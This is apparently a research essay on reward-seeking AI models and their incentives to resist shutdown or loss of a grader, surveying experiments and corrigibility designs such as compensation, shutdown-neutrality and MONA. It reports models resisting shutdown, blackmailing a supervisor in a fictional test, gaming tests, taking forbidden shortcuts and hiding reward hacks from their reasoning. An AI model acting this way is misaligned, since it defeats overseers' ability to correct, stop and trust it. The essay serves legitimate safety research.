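Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which cheating on the tests earned reward, and Højmark and colleagues measured how this changed the models' response to graders. They averaged the gap on single expressions over the three pairings that included the grader:

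| Model | Before training on hackable tasks | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents did not mention the cheats the models had learned, so training that rewarded cheating had made the models more likely to follow a grader's wishes on an unrelated matter.

Turner, who argued in 2022 that trained agents do not optimise reward, replies that reward hacking doesn't refute this. Turner says people use the term both for finding an unintended solution that scores well and for trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by tampering with the program that calculates it. Almost all observed cases are unintended solutions. Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards altering its own reward function. Claude altered it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.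 A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may only mean that it is trying to do well, or it may be repeating how people write about AI.

The result for gpt-oss-120b is harder to explain as a collection of tricks. But a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense need not be what Turner calls a reward optimizer, a model that reliably chooses reward over doing the task. In the coding-style experiments, the model does the task either way and only chooses a style. In the promise experiment, it acts dishonestly but still completes the task. These results don't show whether the models would abandon a task to get a reward.

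Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. Because they have read about graders and reward, training can strengthen any tendency to think about them from the start. In Byrnes's account of the reward button, by contrast, the agent learns about the electrical signal too late to start wanting it. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a reward optimiser. The prediction would be wrong if researchers found a model that chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward signal, without having been instructed or shown how to do so.

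In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested in November whether giving a model a good character first would prevent all this. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, to follow a written constitution whose rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

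One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests that came in a particular form. In the model without character training, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often as the model without character training. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. In a separate experiment, the character-trained models also learned to cheat on coding tasks.

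The character-trained models differed from the original model more in their reasoning than in their behaviour. They argued that their rules did not apply to the request before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. Explaining the purpose of the rules in the constitution made little difference. The character-trained models still cheated less often than the original on a set of short written tasks unlike those used in the training.

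We can't conclude that these models wanted the grader's approval, since the reward may have just strengthened the behaviour that earned it. Khursheed and colleagues also did not threaten to take the grader away. But their results show that someone judging a model should find out what its later training rewarded, rather than rely on the character its developers first gave it.

### What different reward-seekers would protect

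Two models may both earn high reward but have very different reasons to resist interference. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why training may not distinguish between them. In their model, training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns strengthened. Several motives meet this condition:

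- The model wants reward.
- It wants to keep its influence over how the AI behaves after training.
- It has some long-term goal, and does well in training because it can pursue the goal only if developers deploy it. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a model a schemer.
- It has many narrower motives that together produce high reward.

One example is a model that wants a high number in its log files, where the system records its reward. If passing the tests is the best way to raise that number, the model will pass them, and training will strengthen its motive. The logged number and the reward used for training have always gone together, so the difference appears only when the model gets a chance to change the log without changing that reward.

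Which motive develops depends on other influences. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler for a network to represent, which favours wanting reward or scheming. But a set of specialised habits is quicker to use, because the model doesn't have to work out each time what would earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that current models often don't discover behaviour that would have earned more reward, and so stay close to what they learned from human text.

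In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen classifies models that aim at reward, or at something close to it, by their exact goals. These goals imply different reasons to resist losing the source of reward.

| What the model wants | What it has a reason to resist | What it has no reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| High reward in the present episode | Interference that would lower its score before the episode's reward is settled | Retraining, replacement or a new grader after that |
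| A high return on its present action | Interference that would lower the reward still to come, if this one action can prevent it | Interference that affects only the return on its other actions |
| Influence in deployment | Retraining that would change what it wants, or a decision not to deploy it | The loss of a grader, or a low score, if developers deploy it anyway |

Reinforcement learning strengthens each action in proportion to the return that follows it. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action in the episode then has the same return, so a model that seeks return on each action behaves like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. The difference can matter when rewards arrive at several points. Mallen expects a model that seeks return only on its present action to be less able to carry out a long plan against its developers,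 because the plan would need cooperation between actions that are each chosen for their own return. But Mallen also warns against relying on this, since actions that gained control of the reward system could easily reward all the others.

A model that wants reward in the present episode has more reward to protect the longer it thinks the episode lasts. An episode is all the actions that share a reward, and it need not be a single conversation. Suppose a model writes some code and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in it. The review is a new episode, so the model has no reason to hide its own mistakes. For the same reason, Mallen doesn't expect such a model to cover up for another copy of itself that it has to monitor. But if it came to see its whole deployment as one episode, it would have far more reward to protect, like the lamp robot with a discount factor close to 1.

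Mallen also asks what reward-seekers do when there is no grader. Some may act as though they are in training however strong the evidence against it, and keep trying to satisfy an imagined grader. Switching off the real grader would make little difference to them. In others, the desire for reward may weaken as they become more confident that nobody is training them, and their other motives may take over. In either case, the model need not protest when the grader is removed, and developers would see at most a change in how it does its work.

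One way to look for reward-seekers is what Mallen calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants reward now should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then change it, but one that wants influence in deployment should decline to avoid detection. Declining therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. A model may also decline because it doesn't trust the offer, and training models to pass the test may only teach them this distrust.

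Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In a list of open problems, Apollo Research suggests testing this by changing what models believe about the graders' power. A model that stops pleasing graders once it believes they can't affect its long-term goals was probably pleasing them for the sake of those goals. That result would be more worrying, because such a model would have a reason to escape the grader rather than keep it. Apollo Research thinks the reward-seeking seen today is more likely an end in itself.

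In such tests, deliberately low scores can look like resistance when they have another cause. Apollo Research taught Kimi K2.5 that scoring too well on a benchmark would lead people to remove some of its abilities, to see whether it would score badly on purpose to prevent this. It sometimes did score badly on purpose, but its reasoning showed that it treated the abilities as already gone and was acting accordingly.

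### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Many tests of resistance involve shutting the model down. The most thorough that Thorstad discusses is by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

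An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers told it to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposed ambiguous instructions as a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The company's interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version of it 1,000 times. The team used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its very next step was the one that would shut it down.

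| What the model had to deal with | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice during the task, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| The same notice, after an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, but shutdown only after it has finished the task | 100% |

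Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, and the strict measure counted these runs as failures to comply, so not all of the 93% of runs outside the 7% were resistance. With the clear statement, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. When Gemini did not comply, its reasoning was about finishing the task or keeping its progress. Its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of these cases without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the rarer cases with one.

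A commenter on the post objected that clear instructions don't show what the model was thinking before it received them. The commenter argued that it may have realised that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, but cared more about obeying. One of the researchers replied that protecting a particular task from shutdown is different from seeking to survive in general, and is enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the argument about instrumental goals requires nothing more, since a model that reasons this way about one task can do so about many. We think each is partly right. The experiments give little evidence that models want to survive for its own sake, but they do show that models will sometimes obstruct a shutdown to finish what they were asked to do.

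These tests provide more limited evidence about whether a model would resist losing its source of reward. When shutdown came after the task, the model had nothing left to lose. Its compliance is evidence against a general drive to keep running, but we would expect the same compliance from a model that cares about the task or its score. Compliance with the clear instructions is similarly ambiguous. An obedient model should follow them, but so should a model that wants approval, since a grader would presumably reward it for doing so.

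The news about replacement does, however, threaten a model's influence in deployment. Perfect compliance is therefore some evidence that these models were not seeking influence, although a model that recognised the test might also have complied to avoid being replaced.

Thorstad describes another test in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggest that models are generally reluctant to harm other agents. Both tests were about keeping models running, and neither involved the loss of a grader, so we can't use them to estimate how hard a model would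 work to keep one.

### Breaking rules to finish a job

The shutdown tests left open whether models protect their tasks when the instructions are clear and the situation is ordinary. *Instrumental Choices*, a 2026 preprint by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing jobs. In some, the model had to preserve a training run that was due to end, or complete an analysis before its machine went out of service. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that broke the rules. Every model did each job in eight versions, three times per version, for 1,680 runs in total.

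The models took a forbidden or unofficial shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 85% of the cases. The different versions of the jobs show what made a shortcut more likely:

| Version | Compared with | Change in the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The official procedure can't work | The ordinary version | +15.7 points |
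| The rules permit the shortcut | The ordinary version | +6.2 points |
| The rules are vague | The ordinary version | +4.8 points |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | A permitted shortcut that helps | −7.6 points |

Telling the models that the job was critical had no comparable effect. They broke the rules mainly when they had no other way to succeed. Similarly, the lamp robot has much more reason to resist if no second lamp is within reach. The version with a useless shortcut serves the same purpose as the lamp fixed to the floor, because it shows that the models took the shortcut at least partly for what it achieved.

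But these models were protecting the completion of a job described in the prompt. They had no reward to lose, and nobody threatened to remove a grader. The results are therefore relevant to a reward source only if a model has learned to treat keeping the source as part of its task, or if it will take similar steps for the sake of approval. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and a blocked procedure, a reminder of the rules cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. So even the models that took shortcuts most often were usually willing to leave the job unfinished when reminded of the rules.

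In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) explains how reward could teach models to break rules like these. Suppose finishing a job earns 10 points, a monitor takes away 20 points if it detects a violation, and the honest route has failed. Breaking the rule earns 10 − 20q points on average, where q is the chance of detection, so it is worthwhile if q is below one half. Further training may also make the agent less safe by making it better at avoiding detection, which lowers q. Baum adds that a model that can tell safety training from task training may learn to respect the rules only in safety training. This is an argument about incentives, and the numbers are invented, but it gives a reason not to assume that low rates of rule-breaking will stay low with more training.

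### When a model stops mentioning the grader

Several of these studies relied on a model's written reasoning to explain what it did, which is less reliable evidence if training affects what the model writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety and security report, published in October. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the training process put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of reward hacks in which the model gave no hint of what it was doing rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks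 about as often as before.

These figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself, and they don't show whether a model would protect its grader. A model that seeks a high score may have reason to protect the parts of its oversight that bring reward and to remove the parts that take it away, such as a monitor that can only lower its score.

Researchers can compare what a model does under different beliefs without reading its reasoning. In the o3 experiments, the checkpoints' reasoning mentioned the grader in at most 32% of runs on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, but their final actions were aimed at the grader in at least 39%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

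*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report from December which found that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. They may have come to care more about doing the task properly, or they may have learned that graders now punish cheating. The same comparison would help distinguish these explanations. If the models have learned that graders punish cheating, a copy trained on documents in which graders reward cheating should start to cheat again.

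## Design choices that weaken the incentive

An agent gains by resisting when p × G > C, where p is the chance that resistance succeeds, G is the reward it would save and C is the reward it gives up by resisting. Better locks lower p, but a capable agent may find a way around them. Most other designs lower G, raise C or change the agent's goals. Learning rules that ignore interruption, simulated worlds that conceal it and learning processes that the agent can't influence mainly address overrides and changes to the agent's goals, so they do little to prevent resistance when someone removes the source of reward.

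### Paying the agent for its loss

The most direct way to reduce G is to give the robot a compensating reward when it loses its lamp. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's future rewards are worth 10 points if nobody interferes and 2.71 if the caretaker takes the lamp after three more rewards, so it stands to lose 7.29. Discounting multiplies the value of the compensating reward by 0.9³, so the program has to give 10 points when the lamp is taken to make up the loss. Accepting removal is then worth 2.71 + 7.29 = 10, while even a perfect bolt is worth only 8.1.

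| Payment when the lamp goes | Value of accepting removal | What the robot has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.71 | Bolt the door if the bolt has more than a 26% chance of holding |
| 5 | 6.36 | Bolt the door if the bolt has more than a 52% chance of holding |
| 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| 12 | 11.46 | Get the lamp removed |

Suppose the robot can give up one point to call the caretaker, who then takes the lamp at once. With compensation of 12 points, calling is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than the 10 points the robot would get if left alone. A robot that is compensated too much would therefore get rid of its lamp even if nobody had planned to take it.

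The compensation doesn't have to be exact, because the robot loses some points by bolting the door or calling the caretaker. In this example, any compensation between about 7.4 and 11.1 points gives it no reason to do either. But if the robot could influence the caretaker without losing points, such as through a casual remark, only compensation of exactly 10 points would remove its incentive to do so.

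The right amount of compensation also depends on the interference. If the caretaker moves the lamp four steps away, the robot misses four rewards, worth 3.44 points at the time of the move. If it received 10 points for every such move, it would want the caretaker to keep moving the lamp. Compensation in points also doesn't work if the robot wants the lamp itself rather than the points.

Designers may not know the right amount in advance, but the program can calculate it when the change happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a corrective reward for an agent that switches from one reward function to another:

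payment = value expected under the old function − value expected under the new one

The correction adds the old value to make up for what the agent loses, and subtracts the new value so that the agent gains nothing by preparing for the switch. In one example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Without the correction, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks later. With the correction, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves drinks afterward.

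They also show how to make an agent plan as if an event will never happen. If the agent's total reward is the same constant whenever the event occurs, its actions can't change its reward in that case, so it plans only for cases where the event doesn't occur. This works only if the agent can't affect the event's probability. It wouldn't work for the caretaker's visit as long as the robot can bolt the door, because the robot could compare the constant with what it would earn otherwise and try to cause or prevent the visit.

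### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested compensation on a simulated agent that plans with perfect knowledge of its small world. The agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At the end of the sixth step, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

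Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever it had any power to do so. Holtman then raised the reward for electric cars after the press. At 2 points per car the lobbying stopped, because the agent could earn as much after the press as before. At 2.5 points the agent lobbied for an earlier press and got one after five steps. At 3 points it got one after three steps.

Holtman's remedy gives the agent the difference between the old and new values at the moment of the press, much as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's method. If the factory ran forever with a discount factor of 0.9, ten petrol cars per step would be worth 200 points and ten electric cars 100, so the agent would receive 100 points. With this added reward, the simulated agent did not lobby, even when a single lobbying action could have moved the press by five steps.

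The agent still protects its reward function, including the rule that compensates it. It would not take an action that raised the pre-press reward for electric cars to 2 points or more, because its successor might then build electric cars too early. The agent therefore might resist a caretaker who edits the program in some other way, although it does not resist one who uses the button.

The agent will give up this protection if offered enough in return. Holtman tested this by offering it extra petrol cars to delete the compensation rule. It refused four cars but accepted six, and then began lobbying to delay the button press. A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the required offer to 5,006 cars. But Holtman warns that a very high penalty could lead an agent to build elaborate defences against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. It would also make the agent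 easy to blackmail, since it would give in even to threats that were not very credible.

Compensation also leaves the agent unprepared for what comes after the press. In one simulation, the agent could give up one car to stop a process that would later disable electric car production. It didn't, and soon after the press it could build nothing. Holtman fixed this by penalizing the agent for letting the value of the future after a press fall too low. In another simulation, the agent interrupted production just before the press to make an improvement to its petrol line that it never got to use. A compensated robot that is about to lose its lamp might similarly spend the last hour polishing it.

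Small advantages can also sway an indifferent agent. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised that step's car production by 1%, and left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%. Designers should therefore make tampering reduce the agent's reward, even if the agent has nothing to gain from it.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that Armstrong's and Holtman's proposals specify what an agent should value but not how to train it to have those values. This is a serious gap for a neural network, which may learn to pursue something other than the reward it receives in training.

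### Neutrality about how long a run lasts

Designers could instead train an agent not to weigh a longer future against a shorter one. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, did this with agents that collect coins in a small grid. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end. The agent goes through the same grid many times, and its reward for a coin worth c is

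λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible run lengths, and a is how many earlier runs had the same length as this one. m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9.

Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one four times in a row. In the fifth run, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81 for choosing the long one again and by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for choosing the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between the lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can in the time it has.

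The agents learned to do this. They pressed the delay button about half the time, while agents with an ordinary reward function almost always pressed it. They collected 90% of what was available for the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and to grids that the agents had not seen in training. The networks still varied the length of their runs, though less evenly. They also collected 74% of the available coins, compared with 64–67% for ordinary agents, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

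An agent that chooses at random between a long and a short run might still resist shutdown. Thornley argues that an agent trained to choose this way, if it is otherwise competent, will not give anything up to make one length more likely than the other. It would make little sense for the agent to choose at random and then sacrifice something to change the odds.

An online account of the work, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a test of this prediction on two language models. In one example, a model drafting a speech can spend time changing when it will probably be shut down.

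| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence the timing | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its average score should influence the timing of the shutdown, but a neutral model should not, because doing so would make its speech worse whenever the shutdown came. Training on simpler choices that involved no chance lowered the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B, and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, influencing shutdown was the more likely choice on more than half of the 500 prompts before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards. The effect carries over to a new kind of question, but the models only chose between written options, and 23–30% is still too high for an agent that faces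 the choice often.

Thorstad objects that these scores overstate how useful the method's agents are, because the scores compare each run only with others of the same length. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that chooses each half the time gets a perfect score but averages 50.5 coins, when it could have had 100. Thornley replies that neutral agents can still make long-term investments, since they care about what they will have achieved if they are still running later. This answers part of the objection, but such an agent would still not give anything up for more time, even when the time was worth having.

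Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it will almost certainly keep running and earn another $100, but if it steals, people will almost certainly shut it down first. A neutral agent steals, because for any given time of shutdown, stealing earns $1 more. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it, which is better than having an agent that behaves well until someone tries to stop it.

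### Would neutrality protect the caretaker?

An agent trained to be neutral about shutdown would still care about losing its lamp. Thornley defines the length of a run by when the agent receives a shutdown signal, so that a neutral robot will still avoid being hit by a car. Suppose a robot is certain to receive the signal at the fifth step. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 points or none, for an average of 2. If it waits one step for the cars to pass, it earns 3, so it waits. The lamp robot would likewise bolt its door, because it earns more before shutdown if the lamp stays.

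But Thornley mentions that similar conditions could apply wherever we want an agent to have preferences within certain situations and none between them. We could therefore try to train the robot to be neutral about how long the lamp stays. It would then compare only futures in which the lamp goes at the same time:

| | If the lamp goes after three rewards | If the lamp stays |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 2.71 | 10 |
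| Bolt the door | 0.81 | 8.1 |

Leaving the door open is better in both columns. As long as the robot thinks both outcomes are possible whatever it does, it should not bolt the door, however well the bolt works. The training would have to remove the comparison between 8.1 and 2.71, which favoured bolting.

None of these experiments tried this. The training would need many runs in which the robot could choose how long the lamp stayed, and a robot that learned the lesson might be careless with its lamp. It would do something likely to break the lamp if that earned a bonus point.

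### Short horizons and an overseer's foresight

A robot with a discount factor of zero would never bolt the door, but it would be nearly useless, because it would have no reason to step towards the lamp from across the room.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have a person or another model supply the missing foresight. The method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

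immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer gives the robot points for each step towards the lamp, so it crosses the room. It gets no points for walking to the bolt unless the overseer thinks bolting the door is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues to prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. In our terms, the training reduces G to zero for any interference that comes after the present reward.

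Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA wrote better tests and earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setting closest to resistance was a grid in which an agent could block the camera that monitored it. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and scored twice, while the MONA agent left it alone and scored once.

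In approval-based training, the overseer must judge an action before seeing its outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on outcomes, agents could again learn to set up later rewards. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action, or to keep the overseer from leaving before giving approval. The method also removes only the incentive that this training would create, so a model that already wants to keep its source of reward, perhaps because of earlier training, may continue to want it.

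MONA's main drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would not have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for much more capable agents, whose harmful plans people might also be unable to understand. In early 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

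### Rationing rewards and satisfying wants

Designers can also pay out reward in such a way that an agent has little to gain from securing a long supply. This is the purpose of Bostrom's reward tokens, the first of which is worth 99% of everything the AI could ever gain. Suppose that the AI has at least a 99% chance of the next token if it cooperates and at most a 98% chance if it rebels, and that losing a token ends the supply. Then

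- cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, even if the AI never receives another token;
- rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, even if it secures every later token.

The guaranteed difference is only 0.0001. It grows to about 0.01 if a cooperating AI can expect later tokens on the same terms. But if losing a token only delayed the next one, an AI that didn't mind waiting would lose nothing by taking the risk, and the argument would fail.

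The calculation also depends on the AI having a lot of trust in its operators. If it thinks there is a 3% chance that they won't deliver the reward, cooperating is worth at most 0.97, and rebelling may be better. Bostrom adds that the scheme works only if the operators can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest.

In a simpler version from the same passage, which Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment*, the AI's final goal is that a certain red button never be pressed. The button can be a lump of modelling clay connected to nothing, because the AI wants to prevent the pressing itself. The operators would press it if the AI rebelled, so the AI would lose more by resisting.

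Byrnes thinks that training could make an AI want such tokens. The operators could also divide the keys among several people, so that no one person could release a token. But Byrnes considers this only slightly better than a button on the wall, because a capable enough AI will find a way to manipulate the people or seize the tokens.

Delaying the reward may help for a while, because it gives people longer to detect cheating. In another of Byrnes's examples, a person promises to press the button if an AI earns a billion dollars, but only after a year of checks for lawbreaking and other misconduct. Byrnes expects this to work only as long as the AI can't take the button or manipulate the person who holds it.

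People could give an agent enough of what it wants that it has no use for more, instead of rationing it. Suppose the lamp robot values its total reward only up to a cap of 2.7 points. It will reach the cap before the caretaker arrives, so it gains nothing by bolting the door. With a cap of 5 points, the bolt would need a 45% chance of holding to be worth using, compared with 26% without a cap.

Developers could easily satisfy a language model that wants a high number in a log file by writing the number there themselves. They would have to do so whether or not the model behaved well, and the model would have to believe that they would continue. Otherwise it would still have a reason to secure the log for itself. Even a satisfied agent might try to secure the log if doing so made its supply of reward slightly safer and didn't require giving up anything else it wanted.

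Satisfying an agent's desire also means that developers can no longer use that desire to motivate it, as with the agents that relieved their need and left the task unsolved. The method is therefore more promising for a desire that developers never meant to create than for the desire that makes the agent work.

### Hiding the source

Designers could also hide the visible event that comes just before each reward, so that the agent doesn't learn to want that event. This would change what the agent wants rather than how much it would gain by resisting.

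Byrnes gives the example of an AI that writes emails. When the AI sends an email, people sometimes pause it, read and score the email, then restart the AI and reward it at once. From the AI's point of view, the reward comes immediately after it sends the email, so it never sees a finger on a button or a disapproving face. It should therefore come to want to send good emails, much as a hungry person enjoys swallowing food.

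If an agent can't see its reward signal and is rewarded only for sending emails, it may come to care about sending emails rather than about the reward. It would then have no reason to guard a reward button, but it might guard whatever it needs to send emails. That could still be an improvement, because people rarely need to take away the tools an agent uses for its assigned task.

Byrnes still doubts that the plan is good, and expects the AI to want to get a copy of itself onto the internet, where it could gain power. Hiding the button may keep the AI from wanting the button, but it doesn't ensure that what the AI wants instead is safe.

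Hiding the source of reward is most likely to work for an agent that knows little about how people train it. It is less likely to work for a language model, which can learn about graders from documents without ever seeing one, as the o3 checkpoints did.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers sometimes penalise an agent for changing things unrelated to its task. This should discourage resistance, since acts of resistance, such as bolting a door, are changes too. But if the penalty applies to any difference from the starting state, it can give the agent a reason to resist that it otherwise wouldn't have.

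A penalty meant to prevent side effects can give a robot a reason to protect an object that would not otherwise affect its reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for sweeping, whether or not a nearby lamp is present. To stop it from knocking things over, its designers take away 1 point for every step on which the lamp is not where it was at the start. The caretaker plans to take the lamp after three more steps. If the robot lets this happen, its future is worth 10 − 7.29 = 2.71. If it spends two steps bolting the door and the bolt holds, its future is worth 8.1. These figures are the same as for the robot that earned its points beside the lamp, so this robot should also bolt the door if the bolt has more than a 26% chance of holding.

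Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one of their grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal elsewhere, and the sushi isn't in its way. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, which would change the world.

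The solution is to choose a different baseline, the state with which the penalty compares the world. One option is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would then have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent can leave it alone. The caretaker would also have taken the lamp, so the sweeping robot loses nothing when that happens. For a robot that does earn points from the lamp, this baseline discourages resistance. If the robot keeps the lamp and is penalized 1 point for every step on which the lamp would have been gone, the penalty cancels all the points the lamp earns it, so it has missed two points without gaining any.

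However, this baseline can make an agent undo its good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current state. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as a new change. For the lamp, the comparison has to extend to a forecast of the caretaker's visit, because the lamp's absence appears only then. Immediately after the robot bolts the door, the only difference is the bolt. If the bolt is certain to hold, a single penalty for using it would have to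 exceed 5.39 points to deter a robot that earns its points from the lamp.

The choice of baseline also matters if the robot fails to foresee the caretaker's visit. Suppose the robot predicts that the lamp would still be there if it did nothing. When the caretaker takes the lamp, a penalty for departing from that prediction gives the robot a reason to fetch it back. If the baseline is instead reset at each step, it no longer includes the lamp after the caretaker takes it, so the penalty discourages the robot from bringing it back.
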